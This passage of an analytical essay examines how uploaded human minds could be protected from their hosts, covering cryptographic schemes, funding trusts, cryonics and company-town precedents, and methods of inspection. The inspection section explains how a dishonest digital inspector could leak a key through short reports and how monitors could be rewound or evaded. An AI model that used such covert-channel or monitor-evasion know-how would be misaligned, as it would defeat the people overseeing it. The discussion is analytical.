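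The damage from a broken device depends on what it protects. If a protected processor holds the whole person, a successful attack exposes all of them. If the host extracts the key from a counter, it can rewind and copy the person, but the obfuscated home still stops it from reading or editing them. The controller could require signatures from three devices by different makers. If the host had an independent 20 per cent chance of breaking each one, it would have a 0.8 per cent chance of breaking all three. A flaw that all three makers shared would remove most of that benefit.

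### Three ways to share the hosting

The simplest way to share hosting is to leave complete, readable backups with several hosts. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses how digital error correction could preserve a stored mind almost perfectly. The main danger is that a host will misuse its copy. Suppose each of five hosts independently has a 10 per cent chance of destroying its backup and a 2 per cent chance of abusing it. The chance of losing all five is then 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one host abuses its copy is 9.6 per cent. In the science-fiction story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), an uploaded man goes further and lets anybody download his initial state and run it under certain conditions, to reduce his chance of being deleted.

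Encrypting the backups removes the danger of misuse but requires somebody to keep the key. A threshold scheme divides the key among several holders so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. In the method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a curve, and each holder gets another point. Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person chooses two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to draw the curve

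f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five holders get the values of f at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a quadratic, so the first three holders can calculate the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. With only two points, there is a quadratic that fits them for every possible key. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

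Ruth, the engineer who arranged her own upload, might give shares of the decryption key to her sister, her lawyer, a protection agency and two hosts. The sister, the lawyer and the agency could move her without either host's consent if they had a recent encrypted snapshot. The two hosts could not decrypt it without one of the others.

If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, there is about a 0.9 per cent chance that three or more of the five are dishonest. Three holders can also make the key unusable by refusing to help or destroying their shares. Requiring four holders would cut the risk of theft to about 0.05 per cent, but two holders could then block a rescue, and the chance that at least two are dishonest is 8.1 per cent. These figures mean little if one company or government can pressure several holders at once.

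A threshold scheme protects a stored person, but to run Ruth in the ordinary way, three holders have to give the key to a host, which can then read her and keep an unencrypted copy. One solution is to run her under homomorphic encryption, with the holders jointly decrypting only the messages she sends out. This needs no obfuscation, but computing on encrypted data still takes an enormous amount of computing power. Suegami and Bottazzi point out that such systems depend on committees whose members might collude, and that the committee's costs rise with demand. Fewer organisations can then afford to take part, which makes collusion easier.

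The holders could also replace the counter in the single-timeline scheme by jointly signing each input. Requiring only three of the five signatures would be a poor choice, because the host could show one message to the sister and the lawyer and a different message with the same number to the agency and the second host. If the fifth member dishonestly signed both, each message would have three signatures, and the host could run Ruth on two timelines. If four signatures were required, any two groups of four would share at least three members, so three members would have to be dishonest. The members could also prevent this by comparing messages before signing, but that would add delay.

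The third way is to split the computation so that no host has the whole person. Suppose a synapse has strength 9. The system divides this into random pieces that add up to 9, such as 4, 17 and −12, and gives one piece to each of three hosts. If it splits another number, 5, into 20, −8 and −7, each host can add its two pieces, giving 24, 9 and −19. These add up to 14, the correct total, although no host has seen either number. Multiplication is harder and requires the hosts to exchange messages.

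Fan and colleagues list this constant communication as a main drawback of such systems, along with the assumption that the parties do not collude. Distance adds to the delay. Suppose an emulator advances a brain in steps of one millisecond and each step needs ten exchanges of messages. Between hosts 1,000 kilometres apart, a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds one way, so one second of the person's experience would take at least 50 seconds. With hosts 10 kilometres apart, the signals would add only half a second, but the same police force could seize all the machines in one morning.

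The table compares the three arrangements when each is used alone.

| | Readable backups with five hosts | Encrypted snapshots, three-of-five key | Computation split among three hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the person | Any host | The host running them, or three key holders with a snapshot | All three hosts together |
| Who can stop them | The host running them, until another starts a backup | The host running them; three key holders can prevent a restart | Any one host |
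| Who can copy them | Any host | The host running them, or three key holders with a snapshot | All three hosts together |
| Who can delete them | All five hosts together | Everyone with a snapshot, acting together, or three key holders who destroy their shares | Any one host that destroys its pieces |
| What collusion adds | The power to destroy every backup | The power to decrypt or lock the snapshots | The power to read and copy the person in secret |

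Splitting the computation among hosts gives the best protection against copying and the worst against deletion. Designers can make the system continue when a host drops out, but any group of hosts large enough to run it without the others could also read the person's data if its members colluded. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the hosts could combine their pieces without interrupting the person's life. Encryption that stops a host from reading the data would also stop an inspector from examining it.

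Sharing control can also cost the person money. If all three hosts are necessary, each can stop the work and demand a share. Nash's solution splits the gain of 60 equally among four equally placed parties, so the person gets 15 instead of the 30 they would get with one host. The person would do better with spare hosts that could take over from any one of the three, because no single host could then hold up the work. But the remaining hosts would have to be able to supply the replacement with the pieces of the person's data it needs, without help from the host that left.

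## Whether the person can control the money that keeps it running

Spare hosts, protection agencies and encrypted computing all cost money, and an uploaded person can buy them only with funds that the present host cannot block. Hanson expected uploads to live on their wages and the interest on any wealth they started with, and described one that ran out of money as having to be "evicted" from its brain and body. A host could therefore get rid of an uploaded person, or frighten them into accepting worse terms, by interfering with their money without touching their data.

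### Four powers over money

Control over the person's money involves the powers to earn it, hold it, spend it and set the price of running the person. A host may have only some of these powers.

A host controls the person's income if it is their only employer, or if it can stop them from offering their work to anyone else. The person then has no income during a dispute but can live on savings. At running costs of 40 a day, savings of 14,600 would last a year.

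If the host also holds the savings, it can freeze the account, change the balance or lose the money in a bankruptcy. The person could earn well for ten years and still be unable to pay for the first week of a dispute.

Savings in an outside bank protect an uploaded person only if the person can spend them. Even a million won't help if the host blocks the payment of its own hosting bill. The host could also let its own invoices through but block a payment to a lawyer, or forge an instruction to the bank in the person's name.

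A host that sets the price of running a person can undo that person's power to earn, keep and spend money. Suppose the person earns 100 a day from outside customers, keeps the money in an outside bank and can reliably make payments. If the host raises its charge from 40 to 100, the person can save nothing. If it charges 150, their savings fall by 50 a day.

### How large a fund the person needs

Someone who cannot rely on wages needs a fund that pays for running indefinitely. If the fund earns a steady real return, meaning its return after inflation, then

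fund needed = yearly running cost / real return.

If running the person costs 50,000 a year and investments earn a real return of 3 per cent, the person needs a fund of about 1.67 million to cover the cost from returns alone. Running at a tenth of normal speed reduces the cost to 5,000 a year and the fund to about 167,000, provided that cost is proportional to speed and storage is cheap.

Real returns vary from year to year. If a crash cut the larger fund by 40 per cent, it would have 1 million left, and spending 50,000 a year would exhaust it in about 31 years even if it earned 3 per cent a year from then on. The person could avoid this by slowing down to 60 per cent of normal speed, which would cut the cost to 30,000 a year.

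The Alcor Life Extension Foundation has dealt with this problem for decades. It practises cryonics, storing the frozen bodies or heads of people who hope that future medicine will revive them, and pays for their upkeep from a common fund. In *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor*, Merkle (2012) thinks a prudent portfolio could earn a long-run real return of 7 per cent, but sets a yearly spending target of 2 per cent. He warns that a fund that spent 4 per cent might never grow, because a few bad years could shrink it so much that the same expenses exceeded its earnings. Under the 2 per cent rule, an uploaded person with yearly costs of 50,000 would need a fund of 2.5 million.

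An outside trustee's fees would also increase the sum needed. If the fund earned 3 per cent a year and the trustee charged 1 per cent, only 2 per cent would be left for running costs, and the person would again need 2.5 million.

Hanson argues that if fast uploads made wealth grow faster, market interest rates would rise too, so the person might need a smaller fund. At a real return of 30 per cent, a fund of 167,000 would pay for life at normal speed. But the person would have to own the fund before the boom, and the price of hosting would have to stay the same during it.

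### When the host raises its price

A fund of 1.67 million lasts indefinitely only while the host charges 50,000. If the host raises the yearly price to P, the fund runs out after

years = ln(P / (P − 50,000)) / ln(1.03).

The table uses 50,000 as the host's assumed cost of running the person. The last column gives the host's profit as a share of the original fund, with later payments discounted at 3 per cent a year.

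| Yearly price | How long the fund lasts | Host's profit as a share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | indefinitely | 0 |
| 100,000 | 23 years | 50% |
| 200,000 | 9.7 years | 75% |
| 500,000 | 3.6 years | 90% |

The host can take nearly the whole fund through its fees, even without access to the account, because the person would rather pay than stop running. Running more slowly does not help if the host can charge more per hour of experience or set a minimum monthly fee. The host could also start nine copies of the person and bill the fund for all ten. Any agreement should therefore state that the fund pays for only one running person unless that person and someone outside have both approved a copy.

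A price cap would prevent these increases even if no other host existed. A contract could set the price at 50,000 a year and let it rise only with inflation. But if electricity became so expensive that running the person cost 60,000, the host would lose 10,000 a year and might reduce the quality of its service or go out of business. A cap set at the host's costs plus 5 per cent would avoid that loss, but the host would then have a reason to exaggerate its costs, so somebody would have to audit them.

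Running costs might also fall. If they dropped by 10 per cent a year and the host passed on the savings, a fund of about 385,000 would be enough to keep the person running indefinitely. Under a fixed cap of 50,000, the host would keep the savings.

A right to move also limits the price the present host can charge. Suppose another host charges 50,000 a year and moving costs 20,000 once. At 3 per cent interest, that one-off cost is equivalent to paying 600 extra every year, so the present host can charge about 50,600 a year before leaving becomes cheaper. If moving costs 500,000, perhaps because the new host has to adapt its emulator, the present host can charge about 65,000.

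The person also needs money to move to another host. Taking 500,000 out of a fund of 1.67 million would leave enough for only 35,000 a year, which buys 70 per cent of normal speed. A separate reserve for moving would make the threat to leave more credible. A long contract with the second host would stop it from raising its price after the person arrived.

Hanson advises people to diversify their wealth if they expect to see uploading, so that a fall in wages does not ruin them. An uploaded person could apply this to hosting by buying shares in companies that own data centres. If hosting prices rose across the industry, the shares would probably rise too, but they would be little help if a host raised the price for that person alone.

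### Where to keep the money

An account with the host is the most convenient place for an uploaded person to keep money, but also the least safe, because the balance is only a debt the host owes. If the host went bankrupt, lenders with security over its machines would probably be paid before its residents, and a court that did not recognise uploaded people might reject the residents' claims altogether.

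In a trust, a trustee legally owns the money but must use it as the trust's terms require. Ruth, the engineer who arranged her own upload, could set up a trust before the scan and appoint a bank as trustee. She could instruct the bank to pay the host one month at a time, refuse any bill above an agreed price and keep a reserve for moving. These instructions would work even when she could not get a message out.

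Ruth would have difficulty naming her upload as beneficiary, because a private trust normally needs an identifiable beneficiary who can enforce it, and the upload would not be a legal person under present law. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, makes exceptions for charities, for the care of animals and for certain other purposes. Ruth could use the last exception to create a trust whose purpose was to keep her upload running. Her sister could be its enforcer, with the right to sue the bank if it stopped paying.

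Greenleaf Trust discusses purpose trusts for people who hope to return after death through cryonics or "mind files". But under the model text of the Uniform Trust Code, this type of trust is enforceable for only 21 years, although some states allow longer. Many states also limit the life of ordinary trusts. For an uploaded person running at a tenth of normal speed, a 100-year trust would cover only ten years of experience.

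Ruth's heirs might challenge the trust in court, since they could inherit the money if it failed. If she left the choice of enforcer to her family, the enforcer might be one of those heirs. An enforcer from a protection agency would have less to gain from the trust failing, but would probably charge a fee.

Having a trustee also solves the problem of opening a bank account. In the United States, a bank must collect from an individual a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. The uploaded Ruth could supply only the details of a woman who is legally dead. A trustee can open the account in its own name and keep the trust money separate from its own.

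A company could also hold the money, rent computers and sign contracts. The bank would generally have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company and at least one person who controlled it. Whoever owned the shares could usually replace the directors, so if Ruth's children inherited the shares, they could close the company and keep what was left. A trust could own the shares instead, but Ruth would then depend on the trustee. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow software to control a company with no human members, but other scholars dispute this.

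A wallet for a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin needs no bank and no proof of identity. Anyone who has the wallet's secret key can spend the money, and nobody can reverse the payment. If the key is in a file that the host can read, the host can take all the money.

Memorising the wallet's key doesn't keep it safe from the host. The host may not be able to find the key in the person's synapses, but the person has to type it to make a payment, and every keystroke passes through the host's computers. The host could also start a copy of the person, show it a fake login page for the wallet, and delete the copy after it typed the key. Christiano's sealed home would protect the key, but at present nobody could build one or afford to live in it.

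Outside co-signers are a cheaper protection. A wallet can require signatures from any two of Ruth, her sister and a lawyer, so a host that has stolen Ruth's key still needs one more. If the sister and the lawyer each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one would help the host is 19 per cent. If a third outsider is added and the wallet requires three of the four signatures, the host needs two accomplices, and the chance falls to 2.8 per cent. The three outsiders could also pay Ruth's bills together if the host withheld her signature.

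The co-signers should agree before the scan on whom the wallet may pay and how much. Otherwise the host could write to them in Ruth's name, ask for an urgent payment and supply her genuine signature. A wallet doesn't earn interest, so a fund kept in Bitcoin would depend on a volatile price.

### What happened to frozen people's money

Cryonics patients are a partial precedent. The law treats them as dead, they cannot check their accounts, and they depend on an organisation that has to keep buying liquid nitrogen. They are most like an uploaded person whom the host has paused.

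Some cryonics patients leave themselves money in a "revival trust". Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) reports that lawyers disagree about who the beneficiary is. Mark House, who works with Alcor, makes the revived patient the only beneficiary. He considers the revived patient legally a different person, partly because nobody can be the beneficiary of their own trust. Peggy Hoyt, a lawyer in Florida, thinks the revived patient is the same person. She also thinks a trust needs active beneficiaries in the meantime, so she often has it pay relatives or the cryonics organisation.

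House also appoints a trust protector, who can change the terms and decides whether the patient has been revived. Hoyt asks clients to define revival themselves, and some say an upload would count. Such a definition would matter to Ruth because, if the protector decided that an emulation was not a revived person, she could run out of money while a fund in her name kept growing.

These trusts can now last 500 years in Arizona and 1,000 in Florida, while many other states allow about 90 to 100. Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust* describes a model trust for people with at least $500,000 and a pooled version that takes $25,000. Neither pays for the preservation itself, which Alcor funds separately. Steve LeBel, a retired hospital executive whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, does not want a bank as trustee and hopes his cryonics organisation will do the job. An uploaded person who made this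 choice would give the host power over their savings as well as their body.

The best-known failure occurred in the Los Angeles suburb of Chatsworth, where Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California kept frozen bodies in an underground vault. Perry (1992) found that relatives usually had to pay for upkeep year by year, and that many stopped. Nelson said in a court document that he had maintained one capsule, with four people inside, for a year and a half after its funding ended. Another capsule broke down and went without liquid nitrogen for a long time. Nine people thawed at Chatsworth.

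Relatives sued. Three of the families had paid a total of $31,294, according to Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle*. The court found Nelson liable for fraud and ordered him and the mortician who had helped him to pay nearly $1 million. The mortician's insurance paid $400,000. Nelson had no insurance and little money, and Perry writes that he paid only about $18,000 in lawyers' fees. A right to damages is worth little against a host with no assets, and damages could not have restored the patients.

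Price competition made matters worse for two of the nine patients. Louis Nisco went to Nelson because he charged the least for storage, and Steven Mandell's mother moved him from New York to Nelson's facility to save money. The people who paid chose the host, and their interests differed from the patients'. An uploaded person whose family pays for hosting could face the same danger.

Perry counts 17 documented freezings up to 1973, all of which failed except that of James Bedford, whose son looked after him for about two decades before transferring him to Alcor. Money was also a factor in most of the later failures. But a reliable income does not guarantee competent care. Two people in New Jersey thawed after repeated faults in their capsule, even though the husband of one of them was still looking after it. Perry concludes that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should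 be in charge of frozen patients or pay for them.

The agreement that set up the Patient Care Trust, Alcor (1997), is based on similar reasoning. All five trustees must have arranged for Alcor to freeze them, and at least three must be relatives of a patient or have had a close personal connection with one. None may be an employee, and only one may sit on Alcor's board. Alcor submits its expenses to the trustees, who can approve some items and refuse others. If the two sides disagree, either can call for arbitration.

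This trust arrangement limits Alcor's power to hold the money, spend it and set the price of care. Alcor's creditors cannot claim the money, and Alcor has been unable to take it back since 1999. Amending the terms would require unanimous votes from both Alcor's board and the trustees, and even they could not change the trust's basic purpose. If Alcor ceased to exist, the trustees could ask a court to make the trust independent or look for another organisation to care for the patients.

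Alcor's trust works as long as Alcor and its patients want the same thing, but it would be weaker protection for an uploaded person in conflict with the host. Because the patients are legally dead, the agreement names Alcor as the beneficiary on their behalf. Alcor's board also elects the trustees, and Alcor makes all decisions about where to keep the patients and how to care for them. The trustees can refuse an unreasonable bill, but they cannot move a patient whom Alcor wants to keep.

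Alcor's trust has worked financially so far. In 2011, according to Merkle, it held about $7 million and paid about $170,000 for the upkeep of 107 patients, or roughly $1,600 each. An uploaded person with costs of $50,000 a year would need as much money as 31 of those patients. Alcor's *Consolidated Statement of Financial Position* (2021) listed a patient care reserve of about $13.5 million. Even a well-funded trust still depends on its host staying in business. An Alcor newsletter that appears in Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics* described the trust's endowment as very healthy after 2025, but added that Alcor's operations had struggled to keep pace.

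Rising costs can undermine even a fund of this kind. Members usually pay through life insurance bought long before they need it. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* reports that actuaries expected nine new cases in 2011, seven of them underfunded by a total of $380,000, and warns that such shortfalls compromise the Patient Care Trust. An uploaded person who paid a fixed sum decades before the scan could leave a similar gap, and the host might make up for it by running them more slowly.

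### Company stores and scrip

Coal companies in the early twentieth-century United States often had several of these powers at once. A company could employ the miners, rent them their houses and sell them food and tools. It also issued scrip, a private currency that miners could spend at the company store. A host that paid its residents in credits for its own computing would be using much the same system.

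Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, argues that company stores were less abusive than their reputation suggests. He found that their prices were generally similar to those at independent stores nearby. Scrip was an advance on wages, and miners received the rest of their pay in cash on payday. Most were not in debt to the store. Competition from other stores and other mines limited prices, because a miner could shop elsewhere or take another job. One mine operator attracted workers by cutting his store's prices "to the bone".

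Miners often left their jobs. Caplan's blog post *Unfettered* quotes a later article in which Fishback reports about 115 departures for every 100 coal miners in 1921, close to the rate in manufacturing. At one group of mines, between 16 and 37 per cent of the men whose travel the company had arranged left without doing any work, often for other mines. Caplan uses Fishback's findings to praise lightly regulated labour markets. They do not contradict his prediction that emulations would be slaves, because an emulation, unlike a miner, could not leave and take its skills with it.

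Fishback also argues that renting a house from the company helped miners stay mobile. A miner who bought a house near an isolated mine would have lost money by leaving, and his employer could have taken advantage of that. This is an argument against some versions of Sandberg's proposal that uploaded people should own their hardware. An uploaded person who spent their savings on processors in one host's building would find it harder to leave than one who rented.

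Scrip was worth less to miners who needed cash before payday. In West Virginia in 1908, some saloons and shopkeepers bought it for 65 to 85 per cent of its face value, and most companies banned such sales. Computing credits could lose value in the same way. If outsiders paid 65 per cent, an uploaded person who needed 10,000 in cash to hire a lawyer would have to sell about 15,400 in credits. A host that banned such sales could prevent the person from hiring the lawyer.

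The evidence on company-store prices is mixed. Boyd's *The Company Town* reports a 1922 survey in which company stores charged 4.2 per cent more than independent ones in southern West Virginia and 7 per cent more in Alabama. An earlier study found an average markup of 62 per cent on black powder, the explosive that miners used to break up coal. Miners buying powder are a closer comparison for an uploaded person, who has to buy processor time to work.

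Boyd's own research suggests that being able to move between mines gave miners only limited protection. He found that food prices were as much as 15 per cent lower in districts where few miners lived in company towns, and real incomes in a district such as Illinois were about 70 per cent higher. He concludes that miners could move easily within a mining district but not between districts. Unions were also strong in Illinois, which may explain part of the difference. If the pattern holds for uploading, several hosts under one legal system might compete and still all offer worse terms than hosts elsewhere.

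Companies could also evict people. Boyd writes that leases on company houses usually allowed only five days' notice, and that owners evicted striking miners. An uploaded person with an outside trustee, a capped price and a prepaid move would at least have somewhere to go if the host released their data.

A host that employs its residents can also take back a pay rise by charging them more to run. According to West Virginia University's *Economic Control*, coal operators who raised wages often also raised store prices. If a host raised a person's daily pay from 41 to 51 and their daily running charge from 40 to 50, the person would still have 1 left over each day. A minimum wage would not help unless the law also limited the charge.

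## Whether outsiders can find out how the person is treated

To enforce a legal cap on running charges, an auditor checking the host's bills would have to know how long the person ran, how fast and on how many processors, and the host keeps those records. Fines raise a person's pay only to the extent that the host expects inspectors to catch violations. Customers can't boycott a host over abuse they don't know about, and a protection agency can't withdraw its clients over it. Auditors, inspectors, customers and agencies all need reliable information from inside the host's computers, and the uploaded person may be unable to supply it.

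### What the person can testify to

An uploaded person cannot feel being paused or copied. Suppose a host mistreats Ruth for a week and then restarts her from a snapshot it saved beforehand. She will sincerely tell an inspector that nothing happened.

Her sister could try to catch this by giving Ruth a new word on every call and asking for it on the next. If the host has rewound Ruth to a point before the last call, she will not know the word. The host could play a recording of the call to the restarted Ruth, but she might say something different, and the sister in the recording would not respond to it.

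This test would not catch a host that rewound Ruth to just after the last call. She would be missing the days since then, but the host could run her through a pleasant substitute week before her sister rang again. At 100 times normal speed, that would take less than two hours.

A host with many residents can also choose whom the inspector meets. Suppose it runs 10,000 people and mistreats 5 per cent of them. An inspector who interviewed 59 people picked at random from a complete list would have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one victim. If the host left the victims off the list, the inspector could interview everyone on it without meeting one. The host could also rehearse the interview with several copies of one person and present the copy that sounded happiest.

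Complaints can be false too. A person in a pay dispute gains if a court fines the host, and a rival host might pay for a damaging story. Honest hosts therefore also have reason to want evidence that does not depend on anyone's word.

### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private computers with full access. It would report whether it had found criminal activity, then erase its memories of the inspection to protect legitimately private information. Its source code could be open, so the host, the person and the state could check how it worked.

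*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers a treaty between two states that distrust each other. Each state sends emulations as monitors, who work in joint teams. An open-source program protects the monitors from tampering, and both sides can see what the monitors see. Any team member can raise the alarm independently. Messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide codes in them. The monitors regularly return to an earlier saved state so that neither side can use what they learned to attack the other.

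The length of the messages matters because even brief reports can leak a secret over time. An encryption key is often 256 bits long. A dishonest inspector that could choose among four messages each day would send two bits a day, enough to leak the key in 128 days. If it could report only "violation" or "no violation", the leak would take 256 days and would probably cause many false alarms, which people would notice.

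Someone also has to write the inspector program. Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same problem for "treaty bots", programs that would enforce agreements between rivals. If the rivals build the program together, the more skilled one may hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled rival could design the program and the more skilled one could check it. Here, the protection agency would write the inspector and the host would check it, provided that the agency could write one that was good enough.

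Open code would reveal less if the inspector were itself an emulation, because nobody can yet read a person's loyalties from a model of their brain. Shulman proposes to establish those loyalties by testing copies exhaustively, including in staged situations. He also assumes that the emulations doing the monitoring are willing to have their recent selves deleted, but an unwilling inspector would have much the same complaint as the people it was inspecting.

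The inspector would run on the host's machines, so the host could rewind it as well. If the inspector found a violation, the host could suppress the report, hide the evidence better and start the inspection again. To prevent this, the outside body would have to treat a missing report as a failed inspection. The inspector would also need the protection against rewinding that Christiano designed for the person, so that the host could not show it more than one version of the evidence.

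An honest inspector with full access could count the people running on a machine, measure their speed and look for signs of restarts, but would find suffering harder to recognise. If the host mistreats one person in 10,000, and the inspector wrongly reports mistreatment in 1 per cent of the other cases, there will be about 100 false alarms for every true one. A report of mistreatment should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone pays a fine.

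An inspector that cost 40 a day to run and checked 100 people a day would add 0.40 to each person's daily costs. Constant supervision with one inspector per person would add 40. Shulman thinks a state could afford one monitor for every other resident, and warns that monitors with stable values could maintain a permanent totalitarian regime as easily as a liberal constitution.

### Proof that the person is running

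One commenter on Christiano's proposal for secure homes suggested a trusted outside agency that would regularly check on everybody. It would punish any host that could not show that its residents were getting processor time, or that it still had an up-to-date state of each of them.

The agency could send Ruth a random question and require a reply, signed with her secret key, within a few minutes. A correct reply would show that someone with the key had answered after the question arrived. If the host could not read or copy the key, this would be good evidence that Ruth was running then. But the host could wake her for the question and then pause her again, and even a ten-minute conversation every week would cover only 0.1 per cent of the week.

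Ruth could also tell the agency how much time she had experienced since the last check. If she remembered only two days but a week had passed, the host had slowed, paused or rewound her. This would be useful evidence if Ruth could trust her own clock and the host could not give her false memories of the missing days.

A different test could show that the host still has a stored snapshot. While the agency has access to the snapshot, it combines the file with several secret random numbers and records a fingerprint of each combination. Later it sends the host one of the numbers and asks for the matching fingerprint, which the host can calculate only if it still has the complete file or can get it from somebody who does. But the test covers only the snapshot the agency saw, so a host could pass with last month's file after destroying everything Ruth had experienced since.

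Even a limited check could improve Ruth's bargaining position. In the basic example, the host pauses her during a dispute at no cost, and each side gets 30 of the 60 a day. If the agency can detect the pause and fine the host 20 a day, the host's disagreement payoff falls to −20 and Ruth's share rises to 40. If the fine were more than 40 a day, it would be cheaper for the host to keep her running at its own expense. Her share would then be 50, as under the court order that protected BINA48 in the mock trial.

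### A public ledger

The blockchain that the commenters proposed for limiting copies could also give outsiders evidence of rewinding. Each of the person's posts would refer to the one before it. If the host rewound Ruth to Monday and let her live through Tuesday again, she would make a second Tuesday post that also referred to Monday's. Anyone reading the blockchain would see that her history had split.

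The ledger could also contain news. Some of it might be false, but everybody would have the same record of world events, so a host could not easily tell different residents different stories. Hosts could sign entries too, and build a public reputation for treating people well.

The time needed to forge a ledger depends on the host's computing power. If the whole network takes ten minutes to add an entry and the host has 1 per cent as much computing power, the host would need about 69 days to forge 100 entries that appeared to cover 17 hours. It could pause Ruth during that time so that she wouldn't notice the delay. But it would need a separate forgery for every copy with a different history, because a copy that saw the others' posts would refuse to go on. The ledger therefore makes secret copies require a lot of computing, but it doesn't guarantee that Ruth knows the date. Her sister, reading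 the genuine ledger, would see that Ruth had stopped posting.

Short-lived copies are harder to detect. If Ruth posts once a day, the host can start 1,000 copies from the same snapshot, make each a different offer, and delete all but one before the next post is due. Ruth could prevent this by refusing to answer any offer until she had posted a fingerprint of it, so that each trial would leave an entry.

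All of this assumes that Ruth can read the ledger and keep her signing key from the host. Without a sealed home, the host could write whatever it liked on her screen and sign posts in her name. The ledger would then show outsiders only what the host wanted them to see.

### Looking for hidden copies

The energy monitoring that Chomanski suggests could miss a hidden person even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the electricity used by a 500-megawatt data centre. If running a person at normal speed takes 14 megawatts, the remaining 5 megawatts could run one at about a third of that speed. If hardware became 100 times more efficient, they could run about 35 people at normal speed. Monitoring would also miss a snapshot stored on an unplugged drive, because it uses no electricity.

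Remote attestation, in which a machine signs a statement identifying the program it is running, could help if that program is designed not to run without recording every start and pause. Unless the host has forged the statement, it is then evidence that the records on that machine are accurate, but it gives no information about the host's other machines.

None of these checks can prove that there is no hidden copy, because the host may keep one where nobody has looked. Inspectors may do better to look for signs that a copy is working. An auditor could compare how much legal work a host sells with the hours its registered lawyers ran. A host that sold 14 lawyers' work while running 10 would have to explain the difference. The comparison would not reveal a copy that the host kept in storage or used only to test offers.

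The host's staff may also tell outsiders how the person is treated. Chomanski's proposal to pay outsiders who sue on behalf of emulated animals could be extended to reward a technician who reported a hidden copy of Ruth. He notes that such payments would also give potential plaintiffs a financial reason to want abuse to happen, and suggests that companies insuring hosts against such claims might help limit this.

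### Torture prevention in 16 countries

Nobody has inspected a host that runs uploaded people, so the nearest evidence comes from police stations and prisons. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied 16 countries from 1985 to 2014, including Norway, Turkey, Ethiopia and the United Kingdom. The doctor Hans Draminsky Petersen, a former vice-chair of the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, reviewed their methods in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (2018).

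Carver and Handley grouped measures to prevent torture under detention, prosecution of torturers, complaints and monitoring. Within each group, they scored law separately from practice, giving each measure 0 to 2 points for how well it met international standards. They scored torture itself from 0 to 5, with up to 3 points for how frequent it was, 1 if it occurred throughout the country and 1 if it was especially severe.

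One group of researchers made its own torture scale because existing ones measured how much torture people reported. According to one, torture was much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia. An open country with few cases can produce more reports than a closed country with many. A regulator that ranked hosts by the number of complaints would make the same mistake and give hosts a reason to stop residents from complaining.

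Good detention practice had by far the strongest association with less torture, followed by prosecution and then monitoring. Complaints procedures had only a weak association. When Carver and Handley allowed for democracy, conflict, national income and population, detention practice was the only group whose association remained nearly consistent. Laws predicted torture less well than officials' practice did.

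The detention practices associated with less torture included avoiding unofficial places of detention, telling families where detainees were, letting detainees see a lawyer, giving them medical examinations, recording interrogations and bringing detainees promptly before a judge. According to International Law Observer, complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect but might still give individuals a remedy. International Law Observer also reports that international law protects detention safeguards less strongly than it requires prosecution and monitoring. Legislators who copied the existing treaties for uploaded people might therefore give too little attention to the measures with the best evidence.

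Petersen objects that these are correlations. A government that wants to stop torture will probably close secret prisons, train its police and admit monitors at about the same time. Carver and Handley agree that reforming governments tend to introduce several measures together, though they say their statistical analysis took account of this. The study covers 30 years in each of 16 countries, but the years within a country are not independent of one another, so the sample is small for separating so many causes.

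Monitoring may do more than its ranking suggests. In parts of Georgia, weekly visits to police stations were followed by a dramatic fall in police torture. Petersen argues that averaging this result with weak monitoring elsewhere hides it. But Georgia was also promoting an anti-torture law and educating its officials at the time, so the visits may not explain the whole fall.

The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) points out that many improvements in detention began with monitors' reports. Carver and Handley accept that this can happen, but reply to Petersen that a government could introduce the same safeguards without monitors, as the United Kingdom did. The study was also not designed to evaluate the monitoring bodies that the UN's torture-prevention treaty requires. According to APT, only two of the 16 countries it covered had a working national body of this kind, and only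 for part of the period.

Petersen also criticises the decision to leave out ill-treatment that falls short of torture. Officials can switch to methods that leave no marks or that they can call something milder. Carver and Handley answer that they used the UN's definition, whatever a government called its methods. If inspectors looked for pain, a host could similarly switch to pausing, rewinding or isolating people.

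### Safeguards with a counterpart for uploaded people

Several of the detention safeguards could be adapted for uploaded people, although a host could evade them in ways that police cannot.

| Safeguard in detention | Counterpart for an uploaded person | How a host could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on secret detention | Public register of every running copy and its location | Run an unregistered copy |
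| Notice to the family | Notice to a chosen outsider of every start, pause, copy, restart and move | Leave an event out of its records |
| Private access to a lawyer | Encrypted calls with a key the host cannot read | Read the person's memory of the call, or block it |
| Medical examination | Regular tests by an outside examiner, compared with earlier results | Present a different copy |
| Recorded interrogation | Permanent record of everything the host shows the person | Make its threats to a copy outside the record |
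| Prompt appearance before a judge | Hearing within a set number of both calendar and subjective hours | Present a rewound copy that does not remember the dispute |

Notifying an outsider is particularly useful to an uploaded person because the host cannot rewind the outsider's memory. If Ruth's sister received a notice of every pause and restart, she could question a gap that Ruth did not remember. The host might leave an event out of the notices, but it would then have to keep its account consistent with every later call, bill and inspection.

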